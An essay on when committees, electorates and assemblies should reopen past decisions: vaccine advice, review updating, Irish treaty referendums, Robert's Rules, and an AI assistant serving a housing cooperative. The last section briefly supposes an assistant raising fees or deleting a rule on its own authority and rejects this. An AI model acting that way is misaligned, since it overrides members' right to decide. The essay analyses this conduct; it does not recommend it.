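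The government appealed only the part about the appointees, so even if it wins, a committee will have to vote again to change the hepatitis B advice. At a hearing in October, some of the appeal judges seemed uneasy about Murphy's remedy. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. ACIP had not met since March, and the government said the committee lacked the quorum to make recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. The lawsuit has protected the old advice, but it has also kept the committee from meeting to correct its real mistakes.

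In August 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and urged parents to space them out. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* describes the order as a response to the legal setback. On the day of the hepatitis B vote, Trump had told health agencies to consider matching the schedules of countries such as Denmark and Germany. He and Kennedy may sincerely believe that American children get too many vaccines, but when officials pursue the same result with or without the expert committee, the committee's vote is poor evidence that the result is right.

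Kennedy has also begun to change the Task Force. He removed its chair and vice chair in May 2026 and named eight new members in September, after the panel had gone a year without meeting, as Roy (2026) reports in *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members*. The agency that supports the panel's work has lost 80% of its staff. Aaron Carroll, who heads an association of health researchers, said that "putting people back in the chairs doesn’t rebuild the evidence system". If the next Task Force revises its advice on mammograms, it may therefore have less evidence to draw on than its predecessors.

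### What parents did

Vaccination has not returned to its earlier rate since the old advice was restored. Masters and her colleagues studied the health records of 1,338,961 babies and found that the share vaccinated within a day of birth fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% by mid-2026. In *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling*, Masters (2026) points out that the decline began in mid-2023, more than two years before the vote, so the committee can't have started it. She links the decline to growing hesitancy about vaccines.

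The drop among babies of infected mothers is more troubling. Levin-Scherz (2026) notes in *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence* that their vaccination rate stayed at 97 to 98% from 2020 to 2025, then fell to 93.9% in early 2026, even though the advice for them hadn't changed. Hesitancy alone doesn't explain the timing well, because the rate for babies in general had already been falling for more than two years. The vote may have led some parents or hospitals to think that the birth dose no longer mattered for anyone, as happened in 1999. The study can't prove this, but a panel that narrows its advice should expect some people to think it has withdrawn the advice entirely.

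### Deciding in advance when to look again

A panel can make opportunistic reversals harder by deciding in advance what would lead it to reopen a question. Researchers have worked on this mostly for systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question and usually combine their results. Medical panels base much of their advice on these reviews.

Kaveh Shojania and colleagues, in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007), took 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for later evidence that would have justified an update. They counted two kinds of signal. The first was a numerical change, in which new studies made a result gain or lose statistical significance or changed the size of the effect by at least half. The second was a new finding that would matter to doctors, such as a serious harm or a better treatment. They estimated how long reviews lasted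 before their first signal using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study.

Reviews lasted a median of 5.5 years before there was a signal that they were out of date. But 23 of the 100 reviews had such a signal within two years, and seven were already out of date when published. Reviews of heart disease went out of date fastest. Updating the reviews on a fixed schedule would therefore have been too late for some and wasted effort on others.

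These figures describe medical research of two or three decades ago, and a signal is not the same as a new conclusion. In *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (2018), Bashir, Surian and Dunn measured how often updates changed conclusions. They followed 682 reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. Review authors had updated 43% of them by mid-2017. Among the 204 updates that recalculated the main result, only eight, or 4%, changed the conclusion. Review authors did not clearly update sooner when new trials had appeared, which suggests that many were following a calendar or their own convenience. If most updates confirm the old answer, choosing the right questions to reopen matters more than reopening many.

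A group led by Paul Garner published a checklist for making that choice in the *BMJ*, *When and how to update systematic reviews* (2016). It has three steps:

1. *Is the old review worth updating?* The question should still matter, people should be using the review, and its methods should have been sound.
2. *Is there anything new?* This could be a better method, new studies or other new information.
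3. *Would it make a difference?* The new method or information should be likely to change the findings or make them more credible.

A review that fails at any step does not need to be updated. For the third step, a reviewer can reasonably guess whether an update would change the result before doing it. If the existing trials include 50,000 patients, a new trial of 200 is unlikely to change the result, whatever it finds.

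The hepatitis B question easily passes the first step but has trouble with the second, because the committee had little new to cite. The 2024 breast screening question does better, with new models, newer technology and rising case numbers. But the checklist applies to reviews of evidence, and a panel can also have reason to revise its advice when the evidence is unchanged, such as when a test becomes cheaper. The panel could list such triggers too. ACIP could have said years ago that it would reconsider the universal birth dose once audits showed that hospitals almost never missed an infected mother. Both sides would then have known what to measure, and a new committee that ignored the trigger would have had to explain why.

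Some reviewers now update their work continuously, in what they call living systematic reviews. They search for new studies as often as every month and add them as they appear. Cochrane recommends this only when the question is important to decisions, the existing evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely to affect the answer. Reviewers are supposed to stop once those conditions no longer hold. The World Health Organization used the approach for COVID-19 drugs, which let it revise its advice sooner than a panel that met every five years could have. In November 2020 it advised against giving remdesivir to hospital patients. In April 2022, after new trial results, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of hospitalization.

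### What each extra look costs

Frequent checking has a cost of its own, because chance can make useless treatments look effective for a while. Suppose a panel has correctly judged that a new drug works no better than an old one. Each year it adds another equal batch of patients to the data and tests whether the drugs differ, using the usual 5% threshold. If it looked only once, it would have a 5% chance of wrongly reversing itself. With more looks, luck has more opportunities. Peter Armitage and colleagues worked out the chances in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969):

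| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false reversal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Five separate studies would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The figure here is lower because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to be similar. Still, a panel that checks every year for ten years is almost four times as likely to reverse a correct judgment as one that checks once.

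The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. With five looks, a threshold of about 1.6% instead of 5% brings the overall chance of a false reversal back to 5%. But real differences then take longer to detect, and patients may get the worse drug in the meantime. A difference that would just pass the ordinary test with 1,000 patients needs about 1,500 to pass the stricter one.

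Cochrane's handbook advises against correcting a review's main analysis for the number of times the evidence has been analyzed. One reason is that a review is meant to estimate an effect and leave the decision to its readers. That makes sense for reviewers, but a panel makes decisions that doctors act on, so it has more reason to make the correction.

Repeated judgments near a borderline pose a similar problem, even without a significance test. Suppose that the benefit of screening women in their forties is small, but each new panel has a one-in-five chance of judging it moderate because models vary and members differ. If five panels judge independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will get it wrong. A panel can reduce this risk by changing a grade only when the new estimate is clearly across the borderline. The Task Force might have kept its B grade under that rule in 2009, when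 the estimated benefit had not changed, and women would have heard one answer over two decades instead of three different ones. But the rule also makes the first answer harder to correct if it is wrong.

Panels can avoid some of this trade-off by making it easy to reopen a question but hard to reverse the answer. ACIP did this with an earlier vaccine, against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. The committee recommended it for infants in 1998. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies, and the CDC suspended the vaccine while it investigated. The cases could have been a coincidence, since some babies develop the condition without the vaccine. But studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated babies found a real increase in risk, and in October the committee withdrew its recommendation.

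## Second referendums and motions to reconsider

Unlike a court or a medical panel, an electorate can't decide for itself to look at a question again. It answers only the questions that somebody puts to it, and whoever chooses the questions can keep asking one until the answer suits them. Critics say Irish governments did this twice. Voters rejected the European Union's Treaty of Nice in 2001 and approved it in 2002, then rejected the Treaty of Lisbon in 2008 and approved it in 2009.

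### Four votes on two treaties

Both treaties changed how the EU makes decisions, and neither could take effect until every member state had ratified it. Under a 1987 ruling by Ireland's Supreme Court, a significant change to the EU's treaties requires an amendment to the Irish constitution, and every amendment needs a referendum. Miller (2009) notes in *The Treaty of Lisbon after the Second Irish Referendum*, a research paper for the British Parliament, that no other country held a referendum on Lisbon.

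| Vote | Yes | No | Turnout | Yes votes | No votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, June 2001 | 46.1% | 53.9% | 34.8% | 453,461 | 529,478 |
| Nice, October 2002 | 62.9% | 37.1% | 49.5% | 906,317 | 534,887 |
| Lisbon, June 2008 | 46.6% | 53.4% | 53.1% | 752,451 | 862,415 |
| Lisbon, October 2009 | 67.1% | 32.9% | 59% | 1,214,268 | 594,606 |

The two reversals look alike in percentages, but their vote counts differ. In 2002 the No side won about 5,000 more votes than in 2001, while the Yes vote doubled. The simplest explanation is that few people changed their minds and many who had stayed at home the first time voted Yes. In 2009 the No side lost about 268,000 votes even though turnout rose, so many No voters must have switched or stayed at home.

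### What changed in between

Many Irish voters worried that the EU would draw their country into military alliances. In June 2002 the government declared that it would send troops abroad only if the United Nations, the cabinet and parliament all approved. The other EU governments accepted this declaration, which changed little because Ireland already followed that rule. But the government also added a ban on joining a common EU defense to the constitutional amendment put to voters.

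After the Lisbon vote the government promised a long consultation and said it had no "blueprint" for what to do next. A briefing by the European Parties Elections and Referendums Network describes the pressure it was under from the rest of the EU to pass the treaty by whatever means necessary. In December 2008 it agreed to seek ratification by the following autumn, and the other governments agreed in return that:

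- the treaty would not change the EU's powers over taxation
- it would not affect Ireland's military neutrality
- it would not affect what the Irish constitution says about the right to life, education and the family
- every country would keep a member of the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws.

Nobody changed the text of the treaty. Ireland's foreign minister, Micheál Martin, had promised that voters would not face "the same proposition", but Britain's Europe minister told the House of Lords that nothing in the treaty would change. The British minister was right about the first three guarantees, because they only confirmed what the treaty's supporters said it already meant.

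The promise about the Commission had more substance. Lisbon would have cut the Commission to two-thirds of its size from 2014 unless the governments unanimously decided otherwise, which they now promised to do. But the treaties already in force required a smaller Commission from 2009. So in the second referendum a Yes would protect Ireland's seat and a No would put it at risk, a different choice from the first vote even though the treaty was the same. The think tank Open Europe objected that the promise could not bind future leaders, but those leaders kept it in 2013.

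### Why voters switched

Eurobarometer's *Post-referendum survey in Ireland* (2008) interviewed 2,000 people by telephone in the three days after the first Lisbon vote. The most common reason for voting No, given by 22% of No voters, was not knowing enough about the treaty, according to Agence Europe's *Survey on reasons for Irish "No" vote* (2008). Another 12% wanted to protect Irish identity. A survey for the Irish government also found that people lacked information, and that they worried about corporate tax rates, neutrality, abortion and the loss of their commissioner. Researchers who analyzed that survey found that people who knew little about the treaty were substantially more likely to vote No.

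The guarantees closely matched these worries. *Ireland*, Atikcan's chapter on the double referendum, quotes Pat Cox, a former president of the European Parliament, as saying that the guarantees had left the No campaigners "robbed of the battleground".

But much else had changed by October 2009. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Referendum on the ratification of the Lisbon Treaty 2nd October 2009* (2009) cited a forecast that Ireland's economy would shrink by 10.75% that year. The finance minister warned that a second No would raise the country's borrowing costs. The Yes campaign was far better organized than in 2008, and under new guidelines broadcasters did not have to give the two sides exactly equal airtime. Political scientists who studied the second vote credit the economy, the guarantees, better-informed voters and the stronger campaign. Since all four came together, nobody can say whether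 the guarantees alone would have been enough.

### Would a Yes have been reopened?

Sinn Féin, which opposed the Lisbon Treaty, accused the government of ignoring the will of the people. Patricia McKenna, another opponent, called the guarantees "a devious ploy designed to dupe Irish voters". They objected that the government treated the No vote as provisional but would have accepted a Yes as final.

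Supporters of a second vote could reply that a people may change its mind, and that the question had changed too. An Irish parliamentary committee found no legal obstacle to asking even the same question again. A second referendum at least left the decision with the voters. The committee warned that if parliament ratified the treaty without one, people could see this as a way around their earlier decision.

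A symmetry requirement helps distinguish good grounds for reopening a result from bad ones. Those in charge may reopen a result on a given ground only if they would have reopened the opposite result on the same ground. Several of the grounds for voting again do badly on this test.

*Low turnout.* Only about a third of the electorate voted on Nice in 2001. But on the same day, with practically the same turnout, voters approved membership of the International Criminal Court and a constitutional ban on the death penalty, and the government did not ask them to vote again on either.

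*Poor information.* Many No voters said they did not understand the Lisbon Treaty, but some Yes voters can't have understood it much better. Charlie McCreevy, Ireland's European Commissioner, admitted before the first vote that he had read only a simplified version. If Yes had won, the government very likely would not have surveyed Yes voters to find out whether they knew what they had approved.

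The financial crisis gave Irish voters a new reason to think about their country's place in the EU. But if they had approved the Lisbon Treaty in June 2008, the government would hardly have called another vote when the banks failed that autumn.

*New terms* are the best ground for a second referendum, because Irish law applies this ground after a yes vote as well as after a no vote. If voters approve a treaty and governments then change it significantly, Ireland has to hold another referendum. The ground is strongest when the terms really are different. After Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, their government negotiated exemptions from parts of it, including the single currency, before asking them again. Ireland's second Lisbon vote is a weaker case, because the new terms consisted of one real concession and three clarifications.

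It is reasonable to treat a Yes and a No somewhat differently. A No leaves the existing treaties in place, so a government can ask again without undoing anything. After a Yes, Ireland ratifies the treaty and other countries start to act on it, so a Yes should be harder to reopen. But this does not explain why low turnout or poor information should count against a No and not against a Yes.

Repeating a vote after one result but not the other also favors one side, even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose that Yes has a 40% chance of winning any single vote, depending on the campaign and who turns out. If the government repeats the vote once after a No but never after a Yes, the chance that Yes eventually wins rises to 64%. If the losing side could always demand a second vote, with a third to break a tie, the chance would be about 35%. Both figures assume that one result doesn't affect the next.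 A government that controls when to repeat a vote can therefore influence the outcome, as a chair can by choosing the order of questions.

Only parliament can start the process of amending Ireland's constitution. Every large party supported Lisbon, so the treaty's opponents had no formal way to reopen a Yes vote. A fairer system would give both sides a way to reopen the result, for example by letting enough citizens demand a second vote, or would set the grounds for a second vote before the first was held.

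Even if the government's decision to ask again was opportunistic, voters may have changed their answer because they had learned something or come to care more about being in the EU. The second results also had broader support than the first. In 2001, 18% of registered voters voted No, and in 2002, 31% voted Yes. For Lisbon the figures were 28% and 39%. So the critics have a good case against the way Irish governments used their power to ask again, but a much weaker one against treating the second answers as the electorate's view.

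### Only a winner may ask

The question of when to reopen a vote comes up more often in clubs, councils and other assemblies than in referendums. Many of these assemblies follow *Robert's Rules of Order*, an American handbook first published in 1876. The chapter *Some Main and Unclassified Motions* in an older edition sets out two ways to reopen a vote.

A motion to reconsider is the quicker way to reopen a decision. Only a member who voted with the prevailing side can make the motion, and only on the day of the vote or the next day. A simple majority can pass it, whatever majority the original decision needed. If it passes, the assembly returns to the point it had reached just before the vote. The assembly cannot reconsider the same question twice unless it materially amended the proposal after the first reconsideration.

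The prevailing side can be a minority. If a proposal needs two-thirds and gets 60%, the 40% who voted against it have prevailed, so only they can move to reconsider. MRSC's *Changing Course*, a guide for local governments, says the motion must come from the prevailing side because simply being unhappy with the outcome is no reason to reconsider. The rule screens out members who lost and just want another try. A motion that meets it is also some evidence that a second vote might go differently, since at least one winner has had second thoughts.

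Allowing only members of the winning side to move for reconsideration can shut out the person with the best reason to reopen the question. Suppose a councillor votes against a building contract and discovers the next morning that the winning bid contains an arithmetic error. She can't make the motion, and neither can a colleague who missed the meeting. The harm is usually small, because she needs to persuade only one member of the winning side to make the motion for her. The time limit does more harm. It stops members from reopening the same question at every meeting, but most new evidence takes longer than a day to appear.

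The handbook's rules are looser for committees. A committee can reconsider a vote at any time, and a member who was absent can make the motion, as long as everyone who voted with the prevailing side is present or has received notice. This suits small groups that work on a question for months and are likely to learn things as they do.

The prevailing-side rule is meant to detect a sincere change of mind, but members can also get around it by voting against their own views. The handbook recommends this in one situation, to protect the wider membership. In some large societies no more than a tenth of the members attend a meeting, so a minority of the society can be a majority in the room. The handbook advises some opponents of an important proposal to vote for it when they think most of the society would reject it. One of them can then move to reconsider and have the motion entered on the minutes,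 which suspends the decision until another day and gives absent members time to come.

Under the prevailing-side rule, the Irish government could not have asked for a second vote on Lisbon, because it had campaigned for a Yes and lost. An electorate can't apply the rule directly, since the ballot is secret and nobody can prove she voted No. The nearest substitute would be an independent survey showing that many No voters wanted to vote again. The government's survey asked why people had voted No. Their answers suggested what might persuade them, but did not show that they had changed their minds or wanted another vote.

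### Rescinding a decision later

An assembly can still rescind a decision after the time for reconsidering it has passed. Michigan State University's *Parliamentary procedure* explains that any member may propose this, regardless of how she voted, and that there is no time limit. The voting requirements protect the original decision. A simple majority is enough if members received notice at the previous meeting or in the announcement of the current one. Without notice, the motion needs two-thirds of the votes or a majority of the entire membership.

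Suppose 30 members of a 100-member society come to a meeting and all of them vote. Sixteen of them can rescind an earlier decision if the society gave notice of the motion, but without notice it takes 20. As Cagle explains in *Changing Things Previously Adopted*, the rule protects members who decided from the agenda not to attend. It makes surprise reversals harder and blocks very little else, since a minority of the members present can delay an urgent correction only until the next meeting.

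Ireland's second referendums would easily pass this test because voters had months of notice. The second Lisbon vote even reached a two-thirds majority, though the second Nice vote did not.

Requiring notice does not stop a new majority from undoing its predecessors' work. In October 2000 a neighborhood commission in Washington, D.C., approved an agreement with D.C. Tunnel, and in July 2001 a commission with different members voted to rescind it. The city's lawyers at the D.C. Office of the Corporation Counsel cited *Robert's Rules* in *ANC rescission of previous ANC action* (2001) and advised that commissions may generally rescind earlier actions. The rules ensure that members know what they are voting on, but they apply equally whether a new majority is correcting a mistake or simply prefers a different outcome.

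The handbook doesn't let an assembly rescind a vote after something has happened as a result that can't be undone, or when the vote amounts to a contract and the other party knows about it. A club that has voted to sell its hall can rescind the decision before it tells the buyer, but not afterwards. In the Washington case the agreement had another party, so the contract exception is a more serious obstacle than the change of members.

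The exception protects people outside the group who have relied on its decision, but it can be hard on those the decision harmed. If a society expels a member and notifies him, it can't rescind the expulsion even if the charge was false. It has to readmit him through the same steps and vote as a new applicant, so he may need more support to return than he would have needed to stay. This protects no one who relied on the expulsion, and the society would do better to allow expulsions based on a mistake to be rescinded.

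### Commitments that no member can cancel alone

Under these rules a majority can release the whole group from an earlier decision. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks people who form a view together normally need everyone's agreement to give it up. *Joint Commitment* (Gilbert 2015) contrasts this with a personal decision, such as a woman's decision to have lunch at a certain café, which she can change whenever she likes. But when two people openly express their readiness to do something together, and both know this, they create a joint commitment that neither can cancel alone. Each may also demand that the other keep the commitment, and rebuke the other for breaking it.

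Gilbert holds that a group belief is a joint commitment to believe something "as a body", which means that the members must speak and act as a single believer would. If Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty must not look amazed when he says he is about to prove an important theorem, though she may privately think he is hopeless. Like Pettit, Gilbert accepts that a group can hold a view that none of its members shares.

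Gilbert allows that people can agree in advance on an easier way to undo a shared decision. *Robert's Rules* can serve as such an agreement, because members who adopt it accept that a majority may later rescind what they decided together. A group without such rules has more trouble correcting a mistake, since a single member who refuses to give up the old view can hold everyone else to it.

Gilbert argues that joint commitments also discourage dissent in science. On this view, as Andersen (2017) describes it in *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change*, a scientist who questions what her group believes breaks a commitment to her colleagues, who may rebuke or even ostracize her. She may therefore stop pursuing her doubts and ignore evidence against the group's view. Outsiders have made fewer such commitments, which would explain why they often bring about change. Gaboardi (2025), in *Collective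 Beliefs and the Nature of Scientific Knowledge*, adds that members put up with this pressure because they value belonging to the group, and may fear that open disagreement would break it up. Weatherall and Gilbert (2015), in *Collective Belief, Kuhn, and the String Theory Community*, argue that such a commitment explains several features of string theorists, as their critic Lee Smolin describes them.

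Andersen doubts that whole scientific communities make these commitments often enough to matter. The best candidates are statements from consensus conferences, such as one held in 1994 on stomach ulcers, where a panel of 14 heard from 22 researchers. But such conferences are rare, and that panel called its statement a "snapshot in time", which does little to discourage revision. There is also a simpler explanation for outsiders' success, which is that they were trained differently and so see problems differently.

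In her most interesting objection, she grants Gilbert that joint commitments are everywhere. If so, scientists are also jointly committed to the norms of good research, including sharing evidence against accepted views. A scientist with such evidence therefore breaks one commitment by hiding it and another by publishing it. Gilbert would need to show that the commitment to the accepted view is usually stronger. Wray (2024) argues in *Paradigm Shifts and Group Belief Change* that the weight of the evidence, not joint commitment, is the main constraint on how groups of scientists revise their beliefs.

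These objections are persuasive about whole disciplines, whose members seldom agree to anything as a body. They are weaker against Gilbert's account of parties, cabinets and expert panels, which adopt views by a procedure and expect members to defend them. Even in these groups, a commitment to uphold a judgment is more like a promise among members than evidence that the judgment is true. Members can owe it to one another not to contradict the group's statement in public, but that is no reason to keep quiet inside the group when they find a mistake.

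The prevailing-side rule allows only members who supported a decision to move to reconsider it. If Gilbert is right about such groups, these members may also face the sharpest rebukes for abandoning it. A committee could reduce this risk by letting members ask for reconsideration in a secret ballot. The secret ballot already protected Irish voters, because nobody could rebuke a No voter for switching without knowing how she had voted.

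## An AI acting for a group

An AI assistant that keeps a group's records can compare each new document with every old decision, so it may find mistakes that no member is looking for. If it also drafts the agenda, it has a milder form of the power that Irish governments had over their referendums, because members will mostly discuss the questions it gives them. The group has to decide which past positions the assistant should treat as open.

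Consider a housing cooperative of 40 households. Its assistant is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write and answer questions, and it has access to the cooperative's minutes, accounts and email. It prepares decisions, but the members make them at general meetings, where any member can propose a motion. While preparing the spring meeting, the assistant finds four things:

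- *A cost estimate.* Two years ago the members accepted a surveyor's estimate that replacing the roof in ten years' time would cost $240,000. The surveyor has now written to say that she forgot the asbestos, and that the correct figure is $360,000.
- *A rule derived from the estimate.* Each household pays $50 a month into a roof fund, because 40 households paying $50 for 120 months raise $240,000.
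- *A contract.* The cooperative has two years left on a five-year contract with a laundry company, which bought washing machines for the building when the cooperative signed. Another company would charge $3,000 a year less.
- *A pet ban.* The members banned pets six years ago. Many households have moved since then, and 26 of the present 40 have complained to the assistant about the ban.

### Follow, flag or ask for a vote

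The assistant should flag the estimate at once, because it is a judgment of fact and the person who made it has withdrawn it. The assistant should send the surveyor's letter to the members and stop using the old figure in new calculations. It should leave the old figure in the minutes, because members may later need to see what they based their decisions on.

The assistant should ask the members to vote on the monthly charge. They derived the $50 from the estimate, so under premise-based revision they would simply recalculate it. The fund now holds $48,000, and raising the other $312,000 in the eight years that remain would take $81.25 a month. But the members could also borrow, or patch the roof and wait, and recalculating the charge doesn't settle which option they should take. The old charge may even be right for another reason. If the city gives the cooperative $120,000 to remove the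 asbestos, the members again need $240,000 of their own, and $50 a month is enough. Until they vote, the assistant should keep billing $50.

The assistant should follow the contract. The cooperative made a promise, the laundry company has relied on it, and a cheaper offer doesn't release the members from it. The assistant can pay the invoices and remind the members well before the contract ends. It can also suggest asking the company for a lower price, since the company is free to agree.

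The pet ban is harder. It expresses a preference, so nobody made a mistake in adopting it six years ago. The present members may repeal it just because they want something else, but one of them, not the assistant, should ask for the vote. The assistant hears mainly from people who write to it, and members who are happy with the ban have no reason to write. A family whose child has a severe allergy may have moved in because of the ban. So the assistant should keep applying it and tell anyone who complains how to propose a motion. It can also report the number of complaints, without names, to all the members. If somebody proposes a motion, the assistant should notify all the members and ask who the change would hurt.

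The assistant also has past positions of its own. Suppose it told the treasurer last month that the roof fund was on track. No member voted on that statement, so the assistant can withdraw it without asking anyone. But it must tell the treasurer, who may have acted on it.

### An illustrative rule

The following rule is only an illustration of how an assistant might choose what to put before the members. It proposes reopening a judgment when

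p × G > D + R + C

p is the chance that the judgment is wrong, and G is what the group gains by correcting it if it is wrong. The downsides are the time the group spends deliberating (D), the losses of people who relied on the judgment (R) and the group's loss of credibility (C).

Suppose the assistant thinks the city will probably refuse the grant, and estimates a 70% chance that $50 is too little. If it is too little and nobody corrects it, the cooperative will have to borrow $120,000 at 6% over ten years, which costs about $40,000 in interest. An hour's discussion among 40 people costs $1,000 if each person's time is worth $25 an hour. The other figures are guesses.

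| | Chance of error | Gain | Chance × gain | Deliberation | Lost reliance | Lost credibility | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly charge | 70% | $40,000 | $28,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Laundry contract | 90% | $6,000 | $5,400 | $1,000 | $9,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 |

The rule favors reopening the charge and leaving the contract alone. The guesses can be rough. Reopening is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds the total cost divided by the gain. That threshold is 10% for the charge, so reopening it is worthwhile whether the true chance is 50% or 90%. For the contract the threshold is 200%, so reopening it would not be worthwhile even if the error were certain.

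The estimate has no row because correcting it helps only by improving the decisions that depend on it, and counting both would count the same $40,000 twice. The pet ban has no row either. The share of households that have complained, 65%, measures how many people dislike the ban, so it can't be entered as the chance that the ban is false.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied part of this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* by simulating agents that earned points by reaching holes on a grid before the holes vanished. "Bold" agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" ones reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, and cautious ones did better when it changed fast. An assistant should similarly check a heating-oil price more often than a roof estimate. But the simulated agents lost only time by reconsidering,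 because nobody else's plans depended on theirs.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that members who reopen a mistaken judgment will correct it. If they have only an 80% chance of doing so, the expected gain from reopening the charge falls from $28,000 to $22,400. They may also replace a correct judgment with a mistaken one. Neither possibility changes the result here, but both would matter in a closer case.

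It also covers only one judgment at a time. An assistant can recheck 500 old decisions a month, and if it wrongly doubts 1% of them, it will propose five needless votes. Members will soon stop reading its proposals, including the good ones. The cooperative could limit the assistant to two proposals per meeting and have it rank the rest.

The rule adds up dollars without regard to who loses them. If switching to the new laundry company saved the members $20,000, the rule would favor breaking the contract, even though the old company would still lose $9,000. A promise is supposed to hold even when breaking it would save one side more than the other loses, so the assistant should apply the rule only to judgments. The rule also counts lost credibility only against reopening, but a cooperative that keeps billing from a figure it knows is wrong loses credibility too.

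Most importantly, the rule leaves out who has the authority to act. It can show that the members should discuss the charge, but even an overwhelming result would not entitle the assistant to change it. The members have a right to decide, and they may also know something the assistant doesn't. For example, the treasurer may have heard by phone yesterday that the city approved the grant. In that case the assistant's 70% is badly wrong, and the assistant could find out by asking her.

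Sometimes the assistant can't wait for a meeting. Suppose the treasurer has told it to sign a roofing loan on Friday for an amount based on the old estimate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the company's rules for its models, says a model should consider minimizing irreversible actions and reducing bad surprises. The assistant should therefore show her the surveyor's letter and ask her to confirm before it signs. If she confirms, and the members have authorized her to borrow that amount, the decision is hers.

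Researchers have started to test whether an assistant with several users recognizes authority, but they mostly treat authority as a ranking of people. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) instructs the model to side with the user of higher authority whenever two users' instructions conflict. *Org-Agent* (2026) describes a similar set of tests, MUSES-Bench, in which 368 scenarios contain conflicting instructions and the score depends mainly on whether the model satisfies the highest-ranking users. A cooperative has no such ranking. The chair runs the meeting but can't repeal the pet ban, while ordinary members can if enough of them vote to. An assistant could do well on these tests and still delete the ban because the chair told it to.

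MUSES-Bench also tests whether a model gives protected information only to users entitled to it. The cooperative's assistant needs this skill because members who complained about the ban may not want their neighbors to know.

An assistant must also distinguish what the group decided from what somebody merely suggested. *GroupMemBench* (2026) tested systems that store past conversations for a model to consult later. Leading systems did badly on conversations among several people, and a simple keyword search matched or beat most of them, partly because the systems lost track of which message answered which. The cooperative should therefore have its assistant search the original minutes instead of a summary. With good minutes, the assistant could also give members the feedback that a straw vote requires.

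### Two kinds of agent

List argues that organized groups and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect other people, so they raise similar questions about responsibility. He tentatively holds that, under certain conditions, either kind could be a responsible agent with limited rights. The cooperative and its assistant can also both act on a position that nobody involved still believes. Every member may think $50 is too little while the cooperative keeps charging it and the assistant keeps sending the bills.

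A cooperative and an AI assistant acting for it correct their mistakes in different ways. The cooperative's members can each notice a mistake, propose a motion and vote, and they have to live with the consequences if they get it wrong, such as a leaky roof. An assistant has no members, but the cooperative can instruct it and the company that trains it can change it. It also may have no past conclusions to be consistent with, because a language model that begins a new conversation without notes has no record of what it concluded in the last one.

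List is concerned about responsibility gaps, which arise when an AI system does harm and no person is properly responsible for it. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to his paper, List would let AI systems act autonomously where the stakes are high only if their designers have made them moral or somebody has agreed in advance to accept liability. The reply objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, because this is technically hard to achieve and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also argues that a liability agreement can fill a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible.

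A gap of this kind would arise if the assistant raised the charge to $81.25 by itself and a household that couldn't pay lost its home, because no member would have decided on the increase. If the assistant asks for a vote instead, the members make the decision and can answer for it, whether or not software can be responsible. This works only if they consider the proposal. If they approve everything the assistant sends them, they are formally responsible, but nobody has really checked the decision.

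### How models treat their own earlier answers

An assistant that prepares decisions has to judge whether its own earlier work still holds. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this by asking language models which of two numbers was a city's latitude. Each model then received a second message and could change its answer. The message either showed or hid the model's first answer. It also included the accuracy of another, fictitious model, from 50% to 100%, and either that model's agreement or disagreement with the first answer or no advice. A language model doesn't remember its answer unless the answer is in the text it receives, so the researchers could compare the same model with and without that knowledge, which nobody can do with people.

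Most of the results concern Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 85.0% with that answer hidden and 39.2% with it shown. Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence, although the answer added no new information.

Gemma was not just copying the answer it saw. In another experiment, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma then changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. Its preference for the first answer also disappeared when the researchers credited that answer to a different model. Gemma then changed the answer about a third of the time, whether or not the answer was visible.

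Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%,

so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required. A drop that large would leave the model in this example only 37% sure, and it would switch. Supporting advice had almost exactly the effect it should have.

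The experiment used trivia questions with two options, and AI companies have since replaced the models with much better ones. But it suggests an easy precaution. When the surveyor's letter arrives, the treasurer can ask the assistant to recalculate the roof fund in a new conversation that doesn't include its old calculation, and compare the two results.

The possible grant creates a different problem, because the assistant has to notice that a conclusion may still hold when the original reason for it no longer does. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten models that anyone can download. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. In some cases, candidate B had both priority and the highest score. The researchers then withdrew B's priority, so B was still the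 right choice, but now because of the score.

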